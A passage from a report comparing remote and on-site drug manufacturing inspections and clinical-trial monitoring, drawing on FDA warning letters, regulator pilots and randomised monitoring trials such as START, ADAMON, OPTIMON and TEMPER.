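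The question suited a records request unusually well. A manufacturer must test the identity of every incoming lot of an ingredient, and for glycerin the standard US test includes a check for these two contaminants. If a reviewer doesn't find that result in the records, the company has broken the rules, whether or not any bottle is poisonous. In April 2023, for example, the FDA reviewed documents supplied by an Indian manufacturer whose products contained large amounts of glycerin, then sent the company a warning letter. The trade article *FDA Warning Letter to Indian Manufacturer* describes the case.

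The FDA found no medicines on the US market that were contaminated with diethylene glycol and linked to the incidents abroad. The campaign may have helped keep them out, but the FDA would also have found none if none had been headed for the US. A records request is also more likely to catch a company that never tested its glycerin than one that tested it, got a bad result and recorded a good one. To catch the second company, someone would have to test the glycerin or find the original result.

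### Why silence was enough

A company could not escape these campaigns by ignoring them, because refusing to let the FDA see or copy records it is entitled to demand is a prohibited act under section 301(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Three FDA Warning Letters due to Unanswered Requests for Records* describes three companies that received letters for this in September 2023, after the FDA failed to reach them by email or telephone. One of them, Zhao Qing Longda Biotechnology in China, eventually replied that it was "not prepared to allow the FDA to audit and inspect".

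Twelve of the 170 warning letters about human drugs in fiscal 2023 fell into this category. The practice continued after that year. For example, the FDA's list of sanitisers to avoid includes one from a company in Shenzhen that went on import alert in March 2024 because it did not answer several requests.

An inadequate answer is grounds for action because GMP requires manufacturers to hold the evidence that their drugs are sound. Missing evidence is therefore itself a violation, and the FDA can list the plant on Import Alert 66-40, which covers apparent breaches of GMP. The FDA lists plants that refuse inspection separately, on Import Alert 66-79.

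These rules work well against a company that hides a problem by saying nothing, but much less well against one that sends complete, tidy records that are false.

### Global Pharma's eye drops

Global Pharma Healthcare, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, made the eye drops behind the outbreak described at the start of this report. The outbreak eventually affected more than 80 patients, four of whom died and at least 14 of whom lost vision. The FDA had sent the company a records request before joining the outbreak investigation. The dates below come from the FDA's warning letter, *Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited* (2023).

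| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The plant makes its last batches of the drops for the US market |
| 15 November 2022 | The FDA sends a records request |
| December 2022 | The FDA joins the investigation of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2023 | The FDA puts the company on import alert |
| 2 February 2023 | The company recalls the drops |
| 20 February to 2 March 2023 | FDA inspectors visit the plant |
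| 24 February 2023 | The company recalls an eye ointment |
| 20 October 2023 | The FDA sends the warning letter |

The records request uncovered problems with a different hazard, diethylene glycol contamination. Global Pharma had also listed a paracetamol syrup and some skin creams for the US market, and these contained ingredients at risk of that contamination. The company's reply revealed violations in how it controlled the risk, and the FDA blocked its products seven weeks after requesting the records. Nothing in the FDA's account suggests that the reviewers asked how the plant kept its eye drops sterile.

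The import alert could not remove bottles already in American shops and homes. If the request had also exposed the sterility problems, the recall might have come a few weeks earlier, which could still have spared some patients.

But the visit did not discover the contamination either. Laboratories traced it after patients fell ill. The FDA tested unopened bottles and found 18 batches of drops that were not sterile. Bacteria from three of the batches closely matched more than 85 samples taken from patients. On 2 February, 18 days before inspectors reached the plant, the FDA (2023) told the public that the company lacked appropriate microbial testing and sold multi-use bottles without an adequate preservative.

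The inspectors also saw how the plant ran. After workers had cleaned the filling machine, the inspectors saw a grease-like residue on parts that touch the product. Workers who demonstrated how they dressed for sterile work wore no sterile goggles, which left the skin around their eyes bare. Garments labelled as clean were stained and worn out. Staff first told the inspectors that nobody cleaned or sterilised certain bowls on the filling line. They later took this back but could not produce enough evidence for their new account. If the FDA had asked in writing, it would probably have received only the new account.

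Much of the rest of the letter is about paperwork that a reviewer in Maryland could have requested. The company had no study showing that its sterilisation method worked. It had used two lots of active ingredient relying on a supplier's certificate, and had filled every batch for the US market with machine settings outside the equipment's design limits. Once the FDA knew about the hazard, it sent two records requests about sterility and preservatives to makers of similar products that it had never inspected, and visited some other makers in person, according to GAO.

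An outside laboratory also tested samples that Global Pharma had kept from its batches, and none failed. The FDA gave this little weight, because microbes do not spread evenly through a batch and samples from a contaminated batch can easily pass. Samples from the plant's rooms showed no trace of the outbreak bacterium, but the company had taken them in January 2023, nine months after it made its last batches for the American market. Results like these can reassure a remote reviewer even when nobody has forged them.

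### The torn records at Intas

Intas Pharmaceuticals has a large plant near Ahmedabad, in Gujarat. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, has connected it to at least 398 generic drugs. According to ProPublica's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, FDA inspectors found problems during an inspection that ended on 28 February 2020, just before the pause, and the agency left the company to correct them. The next inspection listed began on 22 November 2022.

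No known document shows a records request or a video session at this plant in the 33 months between visits. ProPublica's list omits preapproval inspections and covers only the FDA, so other inspectors may have been there. On the public evidence, Intas is a case of a long gap between visits, and it would be unfair to count it as a failed remote review.

Three investigators arrived in November 2022. According to the Form 483 that the FDA (2022) gave the company, they saw on the first day that employees had torn up original records and thrown them into scrap areas in and around the laboratory. About 150 metres from the plant, they found a truck waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone. It was full of plastic bags of shredded and hand-torn documents, and employees said the material dated from that day and the day before.

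The investigators pieced together some of the scraps with the employees' help. These included weighing slips for amitriptyline tablets, an antidepressant. An analyst had weighed samples from the same batches several times and admitted not reporting every result. The times on the slips also did not match the laboratory's electronic log. FDA's warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), adds that an analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin of weighing slips.

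The investigators examined culture plates, the dishes on which a laboratory grows any microbes collected from surfaces, air and workers' gloves. They looked at the plates soon after the analysts had counted them and found more colonies than the analysts had written down. For one swab from a filling line for sterile injections, the recorded count was "Nil" although colonies were growing on the plate. A second analyst had checked these counts. The records showed no results over the action limit in the plant's most critical areas since January 2020. A remote reviewer would have seen nearly three years of results within the limit, and by then the laboratory would probably have thrown away most of the plates needed to check them.

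Other violations had left electronic records. Analysts had changed how the software measured peaks on chromatograms, the graphs that show how much of an impurity a sample contains, and some results passed only because of these changes. The laboratory had also aborted hundreds of test runs. A remote reviewer with read-only access to the original files might have caught both problems by examining more than the final version, which Intas's own reviewers had not done. Such access would not have helped with the instrument that measured water content. The instrument could store its results, but the company didn't use that function, so the only record was the printout that somebody tore up.

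The FDA's count of aborted runs starts in January 2020, a month before an on-site inspection that ended without regulatory action. The inspectors may have missed bad practices, or the worst practices may have started later.

The visit also left open what to do about the drugs. The FDA blocked imports of the plant's products in June 2023 but exempted 16 injectable and nine oral drugs to avoid shortages, including carboplatin, a cancer drug, and amitriptyline itself (FDA, 2023). It required an independent reviewer to certify the batches after reviewing the manufacturing records and electronic data, and an outside laboratory to test existing stock three times. ProPublica found that the plant was still under the import ban in November 2025.

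A second Intas plant nearby had a similar history. The last inspection on ProPublica's list before the FDA's May 2023 visit was in August 2019. Since 2021, workers who checked products by eye had been altering their counts of particles and other defects to stay within the rejection limits, according to RAPS's *FDA slaps Intas with another warning letter*. The counts these workers wrote down are the only record of what they saw. In March 2026, after another inspection, the FDA sent the company a further warning letter (*Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, 2026).

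### Looking for a remote pass and a later visit

There is no known documented example of a plant that passed a remote assessment and then failed a visit, or of one that passed both. These would be the most useful cases.

Two reports come close to documenting such a case. *FDA sheds light on criteria for approving PAIs based on remote inspections* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that the FDA turned down some drug applications because of what it learned remotely. *Remote interactive evaluations* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that an FDA official described lessons from video sessions with two makers of generic drugs. But there is no public account of inspectors later visiting those plants and comparing what they saw with the remote findings.

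Such cases are hard to find because the FDA does not publish records reviews that find no problems. If a plant later fails a visit, the agency has little reason to mention the earlier review. The records request to Global Pharma is public because it led to an import alert. European cases should be easier to trace, because one could search for a certificate marked "Distant Assessment" followed by a statement of non-compliance for the same site.

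The cases that become public are a skewed sample. When a check misses something and patients go blind, investigators and journalists review every contact the regulator had with the company, but nobody writes up a remote check that correctly cleared a sound plant, so remote checks look worse than they are. Undiscovered forgeries are also missing from the public record, which makes remote checks look better than they are. Warning letters can't show which effect is larger, however many there are.

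### Known hazards and hidden conduct

Even so, the cases suggest that remote tools do well when the regulator already knows the hazard and a particular document should contain the answer, as with glycerin testing, and that they are likely to do badly when employees are hiding what they do. Better evidence could test this pattern.

The evidence is stronger for the claim about missing tests than for the claim about concealment. The FDA's campaigns show directly that records requests can expose missing tests. No remote review of Intas is known, so the claim about concealment rests mostly on conjecture about what a remote reviewer would have concluded. The drop in data integrity citations that RAPS reported is consistent with that claim, but the loss of visits accounts for most of the drop. Where evidence remains also depends on the method of concealment. An analyst who reprocesses a chromatogram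 may leave the original in the software, but if an analyst tears up the only printout, the evidence is in a rubbish bag.

Testing this pattern would require two teams to inspect the same plants, one remotely and one on site, without seeing each other's findings. If the pattern holds, the teams should usually agree on whether a company tests its glycerin and disagree most often on whether the test results are real.

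## Side-by-side tests of remote and on-site inspection

No regulator is known to have published a blind comparison of remote and on-site teams at the same plants. Several have run remote inspection pilots with some features of such a comparison, and the FDA has begun a large comparison of announced and unannounced visits. The remote pilots mostly assessed whether the technology worked and whether participants liked it, and none counted the faults that remote inspectors missed.

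### What a fair test needs

Both teams have to inspect the same site, because different sites have different faults, and they have to do so at nearly the same time. If a visit follows a remote inspection by three months, the company may have repaired what the first team pointed out, and new faults may have appeared. Even if both inspections happen in the same week, the second team meets staff who have just practised their answers on the first. The organisers should therefore draw lots to decide which team goes first, and keep the first team's findings from the company until the second has finished.

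Neither team should see the other's list of findings, since an inspector who knows that the other team found a dead leg in the pipework will look for it. The teams also need the same scope, the same number of inspectors and similar hours, or differences in effort will skew the comparison. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which team wrote which entry should match the two lists and remove anything that isn't a violation. The sample should include plants with poor records, which regulators have mostly kept out of remote assessment.

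In an invented example, an on-site team finds 20 faults at a group of plants and a remote team finds 12, with 10 faults on both lists. The remote team catches half of what the on-site team catches, plus two faults that the on-site team misses. Together they find 22 different faults.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the on-site team found 10 of the remote team's 12 faults, or five-sixths. If its 20 faults were also five-sixths of the total, there were 24 faults (20 × 12 / 10), two more than the 22 the teams found between them. On that estimate, the on-site team caught 83% of the faults and the remote team 50%.

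The estimate assumes that faults missed by one team are no harder than average for the other to find. This is unlikely in an inspection, because some faults are hard for both teams to find, such as a forged test result when someone has destroyed the original. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 easy and 20 hard. The on-site team catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the remote team catches 55% and 5%. On average they will find 20 and 12 faults with 10 in common, as before, and the estimate will again be 24. But the two teams together will have missed 18 faults, and the true detection rates are 50% for the on-site team and 30% for the remote team.

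The estimate can also be too high. If remote inspectors are better at finding deleted computer files and on-site inspectors better at finding dirty equipment, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict.

Neither problem affects the comparison between the teams. The remote team found 12 faults for every 20 that the on-site team found, however many there were in total. A paired test can therefore rank the two methods even if it cannot measure the share of all faults that either one catches. To measure that share, the organisers would need a known total, which they could get by planting faults before a mock inspection, such as a backdated logbook entry, a mislabelled drum and a deleted test run. Planted faults are probably easier to find, though, than those of a company with years of practice at hiding them.

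Pairing also reduces the number of sites needed. To detect a halving in how often its staff issue written observations at clinical trial sites, the FDA would need about 230 sites in each of two separate groups. If it inspected every site both ways, roughly 90 to 140 sites would be enough, depending on how often the remote team found something at a site that the on-site team had cleared. The FDA routinely does well over that many inspections of this kind in a year, although each site in the test would have to undergo two.

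### How far two on-site teams agree

Two on-site teams would not produce identical lists either. The best evidence on how much they differ comes from clinical trials, where the FDA and the EMA sometimes inspect the same trial at the same site. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) compared 49 pairs of such inspections, conducted in support of 31 drug applications submitted between 2009 and 2015.

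| Type of site | Sites | FDA findings | EMA findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator sites | 26 | 170 | 320 |
| Sponsors and contractors | 23 | 165 | 300 |

The European inspectors recorded nearly twice as many findings, even after the researchers removed topics that only one agency covered, such as computer system validation. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the rules. For example, European inspectors could cite a site for filing essential documents late, while US regulations had no equivalent requirement. The two agencies may also have looked at different records and sent different numbers of inspectors for different lengths of time.

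Sellers and colleagues nevertheless judged the findings comparable. They relied on a concordance rate, which is the share of sites where both agencies had at least one finding in a given area, out of those where at least one agency did. For investigator sites, the rate was 88% for compliance with the trial's written plan, 68% for documentation, 58% for participant protection and 43% for handling of the study drug. For sponsors and contractors, it ranged from 55% for the study drug to 89% for trial management.

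This is a generous measure of agreement. If one agency finds a missing signature and the other finds an out-of-date procedure, they count as agreeing on "documentation" even though they found different faults. High rates are also almost inevitable when nearly every site has a finding. The FDA had findings about compliance with the trial plan at 23 of the 26 investigator sites and the EMA had them at 24, so the concordance rate would have been about 82% even if those findings had been scattered across the sites at random. For the study drug, chance alone would have produced about 45%, slightly more than the actual rate. Agreement was well above chance only for the protection of participants, where chance would have produced about 40%.

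FDA inspectors therefore recorded little more than half as many findings as European inspectors did at the same site. In the invented example, the remote team found 60% as many faults as the on-site team, a similar gap. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether inspecting remotely had caused that gap. A fair test should include some sites where two on-site teams work separately under the same rules, to show how much of the difference is ordinary disagreement between inspectors.

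### The European Directorate's remote inspections

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) ran one of the longer trials of live remote inspection. The EDQM is part of the Council of Europe and certifies that active ingredients meet the standards of the European Pharmacopoeia. It inspects about 40 manufacturing sites a year, mostly in India and China. When travel stopped, it developed "real-time remote inspections" and piloted them from November 2020 to the end of 2021 (EDQM, 2022).

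The EDQM's first three real-time remote inspections were at plants in India. *EDQM's Real Time Remote Inspections* (Baccarelli, 2021), a talk by one of the directorate's inspectors, describes them. Each took five or six days, about six hours a day. Inspectors alternated between reviewing documents and touring the plant through a head-mounted camera. The picture was very good in most areas, but it cut out briefly in small rooms with many walls and did not show computer screens well. In noisy areas, the person wearing the camera struggled to hear instructions. A document camera worked for typed pages but not always for handwriting, so the plants sometimes had to scan handwritten records and send them.

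The inspectors found deficiencies at all three plants, and EDQM (2021) later reported that the pilot had found both major and minor ones. This is good evidence that remote inspectors can find real faults, even at plants with good reputations. The directorate had inspected these plants before and chose them partly because they had no bad compliance history, and participation was voluntary. But no second team visited the plants at the same time, so the results cannot show what the remote inspectors missed.

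After the first inspections, Baccarelli concluded that the remote method was not equivalent to an on-site inspection but could confirm that a plant still complied. Confirming compliance is easy at plants with good records, since an inspector who approved them all without looking would usually be right. It is more useful to know whether a remote inspector would identify the few that no longer comply, but three inspections are too few to show that.

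The EDQM concluded in 2021 that remote inspection "cannot replace on-site inspections in terms of value and effectiveness". It made remote inspection a permanent part of its programme the next year, but only in a limited role. It uses the method for plants with a good record, checks on promised corrections, countries where travel is unsafe, and questions too urgent to wait for a visit (Eglovitch, 2023, *Remote inspections are the new normal, say global regulators*). It does not use it to evaluate aseptic manufacturing, according to the trade article *EDQM's Experience with Real-Time GMP Remote Inspections*.

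The EDQM could have learned more from the same plants. It already had its earlier on-site reports, and once travel resumed it could have sent new inspectors who had not read the remote findings. The comparison would have been imperfect because the companies would have made repairs by then. But if the new inspectors had found a serious, unreported fault that dated from before the remote inspection, the remote inspection would clearly have missed it.

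### Pilots with an inspector on site

Two other pilots put a regulator or former regulator inside the plant while others watched remotely. They tested whether people can usefully join a visit by video, which is easier than replacing the visit.

On 16 March 2022, two former FDA investigators carried out a one-day mock inspection at a Hikma Pharmaceuticals generic-drug plant in Columbus, Ohio. They took turns wearing a mixed-reality headset, which let remote observers see what the wearer saw and mark things in view. The observers were from the World Health Organization and the drug regulators of South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Uganda. They could ask questions and tell the wearer where to look. The wearer could not tell when the connection had dropped, so the other inspector followed the video on a phone or tablet.

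*Evaluation of a Pilot* (Baker, Cathey and Auclair, 2023) describes the results. Baker and Cathey were the two investigators, so they were evaluating their own inspection. The picture was clear over strong Wi-Fi but poor over a mobile hotspot, and documents were hard to review through the headset. Five of the six participants surveyed replied, and three of the five called the technology useful. Respondents said they could write all or part of their own inspection report from what they had seen.

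Nobody counted the faults that the observers missed. The pilot came close to making such a count possible, because the observers took notes as if they were inspecting in person, covering the same plant on the same day as the two investigators. Comparing the two sets of notes would have been a rough test, since everyone followed the same route and heard the same answers, but it could have shown whether the observers overlooked things in plain view of the person wearing the headset.

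Several observers had previously taken part in virtual audits where a company employee held the camera, and they preferred having an on-site inspector hold it. Baker and colleagues also point out that an inspector with a camera could arrive unannounced, which is impossible when the company's own staff do the filming.

The international hybrid pilot could not compare remote with on-site inspection because the two groups of inspectors conferred throughout and gave each company a single agreed list of deficiencies. In the first inspection, led by the FDA, the remote team from Health Canada added a few observations, but these concerned Canadian requirements. The inspectors found the plant non-compliant, which led to a second inspection. Because the two authorities reached that result together, nobody can tell whether the Canadians would have reached it from the video and documents alone.

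The Japanese regulator, which observed the pilot, noted that remote authorities have less information and must rely heavily on trust in the lead authority. ICMRA judged the pilot against 16 indicators, including the quality of communication, the workload and whether decisions came on time. None measured whether remote inspectors had missed faults, which is understandable because the pilot's main aim was to spare plants repeated inspections by different countries. In future pilots, each team could write down its own findings before the first joint discussion. This would take almost no extra work and would produce two lists to compare.

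### Remote assessments of clinical trials

The FDA had more material for comparing remote and on-site inspection in clinical trials, where it used remote assessments more than it used live video at drug plants. Ayalew and other FDA staff published an account of these assessments in 2022, which McGuire and colleagues cite. To support decisions on drug applications, the FDA did 39 remote assessments in fiscal 2020 and 33 in fiscal 2021, about three-quarters of them abroad, according to *The Future of GCP Inspections* (Sellers, Adams and Mead, 2024), slides from a joint meeting of US, British and Canadian regulators.

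Sellers, who leads an FDA branch that assesses clinical trials, said remote assessments had helped the agency judge whether data were reliable and participants were safe. But they covered much less than on-site inspections. Charts by Adams, who directs the FDA's foreign inspectors for clinical research, appear to class about 95% of pandemic remote assessments as limited in coverage and 97% of inspections as comprehensive. Remote reviewers would therefore have found fewer problems even if they were just as good at spotting them in the material they reviewed.

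Citeline's *Good Clinical Practice Inspections Take On Narrower Focus During Pandemic* reports an FDA official's account that staff had to limit document requests and interviews to the most important issues during the pandemic, both remotely and on site. A comparison of findings from those years would have to account for how much each team examined. The slides conclude that remote assessments are valuable but will not replace GCP inspections because of their limitations. This conclusion is based on the judgement of experienced staff rather than a comparison of outcomes.

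### Testing the value of surprise

In an unannounced visit, unlike a scheduled video session, inspectors are on site and the company has had no time to prepare. A regulator could separate these two effects by comparing video sessions with announced visits, and announced visits with unannounced ones. The FDA has begun the second comparison. Its results matter for remote inspection because video sessions give companies notice, and Baccarelli listed surprise among the features of a visit that are hard to replace.

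The FDA started its pilot of unannounced foreign inspections in March 2022. It plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China, according to GAO. Plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks' notice. Plants in the "unannounced" group can get up to 72 hours' notice, though some get less than an hour. Three days is enough time to destroy documents, so the pilot may understate the value of complete surprise.

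Staffing could bias the result in the other direction. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on the pilot's unannounced inspections, while most of its inspections have historically had one. If the announced inspections still use one investigator, the unannounced ones may find more problems simply because two people are looking.

By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions, visa rules and new Chinese security laws slowed the work in China. The FDA evaluated the first phase in India internally in April 2023. The lessons GAO reports from that evaluation are practical. Twice, inspectors arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One plant had gone out of business, and another, which was on import alert, told the inspectors it was not ready. GAO does not compare the faults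 found in announced and unannounced inspections, and FDA officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

The only published results on outcomes come from industry. In EFPIA's survey for 2023, 10% of inspections were unannounced and had outcomes similar to those of scheduled ones. The EFPIA survey for 2025 reports the same, and adds that unannounced inspections mainly affect logistics. These results suggest that surprise makes little difference at large research-based companies, where inspections rarely end badly with or without notice. They are much weaker evidence about plants with violations to hide. Companies reported that only the FDA made unannounced visits abroad, so plants' own national regulators carried out many of the unannounced inspections in the survey.

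*FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025) reports that on 6 May 2025, before its pilot had finished, the FDA announced wider use of surprise visits to treat foreign plants more like domestic ones. In August 2026, two senior FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, published figures for the agency's offices in India and China in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. These figures may include inspections of products other than drugs.

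| FDA office | Inspections, fiscal 2025 | Share unannounced | Inspections, fiscal 2026 to date | Share unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47% | 76 | 87% |
| China | 192 | 19% | 114 | 61% |

The unannounced share rose in China because the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to about 70, with part of the fiscal year still to go. In India that number stayed at about 65, and the share rose because announced inspections fell from about 74 to about 10. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* later reported that the FDA had made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries than in the previous year.

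This change may make it harder for plants to prepare for inspections, but it also complicates measuring the effect of surprise. By May 2024 the FDA had begun only 32 of the pilot's roughly 250 announced inspections, and its India office now does few announced inspections of any kind. If the office stops doing them, the FDA will have to compare its surprise visits with announced visits from earlier years, when it had different inspectors and was choosing plants from a different backlog.

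## Randomised trials of on-site and central monitoring in clinical research

Organisations that run clinical trials face much the same choice as drug regulators. They can visit the hospitals and clinics that treat participants, or remotely check the data those sites send in. Several research groups have randomly assigned some sites to get more visits than others. This avoids the selection problem in regulators' records, where the plants assessed remotely were often the better ones.

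Sponsors call these checks monitoring and do them while a trial is running, separately from regulators' GCP inspections. In on-site monitoring, a member of the trial team visits the site to look over drug stocks, consent forms and other paperwork. One of the most common tasks is source data verification, which means checking that the data on a trial's report forms match the original records, as *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* explains. If the form gives a blood pressure of 130 and the hospital notes give 150, the monitor asks the site to correct the form.

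In central monitoring, the sponsor's staff review data from all the sites without visiting them. They look for missing forms, impossible values and sites whose figures differ from those of the other sites. They would probably miss a wrong blood pressure of 130, because the value is plausible and they don't have the patient's notes to check it against.

On-site visits are expensive. Chêne and Journot (2006), in *OPTIMON*, put monitoring at 20% to 40% of the cost of research. Most sponsors still relied on visits when the pandemic began. Barnes, Stansbury and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, surveyed 6,513 trials under way at the end of 2019 and found that about 19% used central monitoring.

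### START: sites with and without routine visits

The most direct test took place inside START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) assigned 99 sites to an annual monitoring visit and 97 to no routine visits. All 196 sites also had central monitoring, and their own staff checked records twice a year.

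The researchers counted participants with at least one serious fault, such as a missing consent signature or a failure to meet the trial's entry criteria. In the table, "late" means the site reported an event more than six months after it happened.

| Fault | Visited sites (2,107 participants) | Unvisited sites (2,264 participants) | Unvisited rate as a share of visited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious fault | 134 (6.4%) | 85 (3.8%) | 59% |
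| Consent | 56 (2.7%) | 41 (1.8%) | 68% |
| Eligibility | 12 (0.6%) | 1 (0.04%) | 8% |
| Late report of a main trial outcome | 23 (1.1%) | 16 (0.7%) | 65% |
| Late report of another severe event or hospital stay | 34 (1.6%) | 19 (0.8%) | 52% |

Because visits were assigned at random, both groups probably had about the same number of actual faults. Central and local checks alone therefore caught roughly 59% as many faults as the same checks plus visits, with a margin of error from about 40% to 90%. This is the closest available measurement of the gap in detection rates that matters for drug inspection. If visits also prevented some faults, the detection rate without visits was less than 59% of the rate with them.

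The gap was widest for eligibility. Monitors often have to read the medical record to confirm that someone met the entry criteria, and central staff did not have it. But there were only 13 eligibility cases, and site staff were the first to spot 38% of them, according to *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies* (Klatte, 2022), a thesis that reprints a major review of these studies. For consent, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

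The extra findings made little difference to the trial. The most common consent fault was a missing signature page, and when the coordinating centres followed up, they found nobody who had joined without proper consent. Neither group had any known case of fraud or altered data. The 469 visits cost over $2 million, or about $37,000 for each additional participant for whom a serious fault was found. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to START.

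### ADAMON and OPTIMON: fewer visits

START measured the problems that monitors found. The German ADAMON study measured the problems that remained after monitoring, which may matter more to a sponsor. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or reduced monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked all of every patient's data against the original records. Under reduced monitoring, they checked every patient's consent form but only a sample of the other data, and visited more often if they found problems. Sites averaged 5.4 visits under extensive monitoring and 2.7 under reduced monitoring.

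Independent auditors then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients without knowing which schedule each site had followed. They counted only violations that the monitors had not corrected, and found at least one major violation for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under reduced monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers estimated that extensive monitoring could lower the share of patients with a major violation by at most about eight percentage points.

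Extensive monitoring did find more problems during the trials, because it covered more patients. Monitors reported findings for 62% of patients on the extensive schedule and 33% on the reduced one. But many violations could not be corrected. If a clinic skips a blood test before a dose of chemotherapy, a monitor who notices three months later can only record it. Sites also didn't make fewer mistakes with later patients after monitors had pointed out the earlier ones. Brosteanu and colleagues blamed much of this on trial rules that were too complicated to follow. The share of patients with a major violation ranged from 18% to 99% depending on the trial.

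Extensive visits may have improved the reporting of serious adverse events, such as unexpected hospital stays. Auditors found 23 unreported events at extensively monitored sites and 50 at the other sites, or about three and six per 100 audited patients. Late reports were about as common in both groups. It seems that monitors who read every file found forgotten events and got the sites to report them, though late. Sponsors use these reports to spot dangers to other participants, so this is probably the most important difference in the study, though the comparison does not adjust for differences between the trials.

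ADAMON excluded high-risk trials and was not designed to test whether the violations affected the trials' results. It compared more visits with fewer, and Brosteanu and colleagues say they have not shown that sponsors can safely do without visits.

OPTIMON, a similar French study, had a less reassuring result. According to Klatte, its researchers randomised 83 sites in 22 studies and analysed 759 participants at 68 of those sites. Major faults remained for 40% of participants under reduced monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The researchers had set 11% in advance as the largest acceptable relative difference. They estimated the difference at 8%, but it could have been as high as 22%, so they could not rule out that reduced monitoring was unacceptably worse.

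The two main kinds of fault concerned eligibility and consent. Under reduced monitoring, 12% of participants had an uncorrected eligibility fault, compared with 6% under full monitoring, but 7% had an uncorrected consent fault, compared with 10%. Sites on the reduced schedule sent in a modified copy of each consent form, and this remote check caught 80% of the errors. A clerk with a copy can check a consent form as well as a visitor can, because it is short and has only a few places to sign and date, whereas eligibility may depend on one line in a thick medical file.

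Full monitoring cost about three times as much in OPTIMON, counting travel and monitors' time but not any extra work at the coordinating office. In another French study that Klatte describes, monitors checked only the key data for 126 participants. This took 140 hours, compared with 317 for full monitoring, and left errors in only 0.8% of the key data. But the errors they missed led to 587 more queries from the data office, which took an estimated 294 hours to settle, so checking only the key data took more time overall.

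### TEMPER: whether central data point to the right sites

Many sponsors use central data to decide where to send their monitors. This only works if sites whose data look clean really do have fewer problems. The TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested this in three British cancer trials. It matched each of 42 sites that had set off warnings in the central data, such as overdue forms or treatment that broke the trial's rules, with a site of similar size and age that had few or no warnings. Monitors then visited both. The sites were not flagged at random, but testing whether the warnings identified worse sites did not require that.

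The table shows the share of sites where monitors found at least one serious problem that nobody had known about. Re-consent means asking participants to sign again after the trial's information has changed.

| Findings counted | Flagged sites | Unflagged sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88% | 81% |
| The same, without re-consent | 86% | 60% |
| The same, without any consent findings | 69% | 45% |
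| Critical only | 36% | 19% |

Critical findings were nearly twice as common at flagged sites, although with so few sites that could be chance. A clean result from central monitoring was poor evidence of a clean site. Even excluding problems with consent paperwork, monitors found a serious problem at almost half of the sites that the sponsor would normally have left alone. Individual warnings predicted little, but the best were slow answers to data queries, breaches of the trial's rules and general unease among the trial's staff.

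Some warning signs may predict problems better than those TEMPER tested. Klatte describes a comparison by Knott in another large trial, where statisticians scored every site on its data. Monitors found major or critical problems at 11 of 12 high-scoring sites and only two of nine others. But a comparison of 21 sites is weak evidence to set against TEMPER.

Stenning and colleagues found nothing at any site that would have biased the trials' results or revealed a serious trial-wide safety problem. An undated signature, for example, breaks the rules and counts as a major finding, but it does not affect patients' survival.

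### Which faults needed the original records

Some of the same researchers later asked how many of TEMPER's 312 serious findings had needed a site visit. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) proposed a central check or a change of procedure for each kind of problem, and 87 trial staff rated whether the ideas were practical. The researchers concluded that 306 of the findings (98%) could in theory have been caught or prevented centrally. For re-consent, for example, sites could log who had signed the new form and send in the log.

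This is a best case, as Cragg and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the checks knowing what the monitors had found. Some of the trials already used some of these checks, which had evidently missed the faults. Running all the checks at once would also be a lot of work.

The other six findings are more instructive. Three were serious or otherwise notable medical events that the site had not reported, one was a life-threatening reaction graded as moderate, and two were mistakes about which other medicines a patient was taking. For two of the unreported events, the site had answered no to a direct question on the form about whether such an event had happened, and someone had to read the patient's notes to discover the error.

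An older review, of an African trial of a gel meant to prevent HIV infection, reached a similar conclusion. Bakobaki (2011), in *Central and on-site monitoring*, presented early figures from the review, which was published in full the next year. The reviewers re-examined 268 monitoring findings and judged that only about one in 20 had required the participant's own folder. More than a quarter were already visible in the trial's database, and extra central checks could have caught about half. The rest were errors on paper forms and would never have reached the database.

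They also looked at nine more serious findings from a year of visits and could think of no central check for two of them: a site that was never ready for its monitors and a decline in laboratory standards. Both are closer to what a factory inspector looks for than a missing signature is.

Monitors may not have to travel to read participants' records. In an American pilot described by Klatte, monitors read the electronic records of a small group of participants from their own offices, then checked the same data on site. They correctly identified more than 99% of the values remotely. The pilot did not report whether they found as many faults remotely as on site, but it suggests that access to the original records matters more than the monitor's location. The staff Cragg and colleagues consulted thought remote access was not yet feasible in Britain, mainly because of privacy. Privacy was also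 one of the EMA's reasons for ruling out remote inspection of clinics.

### The present state of the evidence

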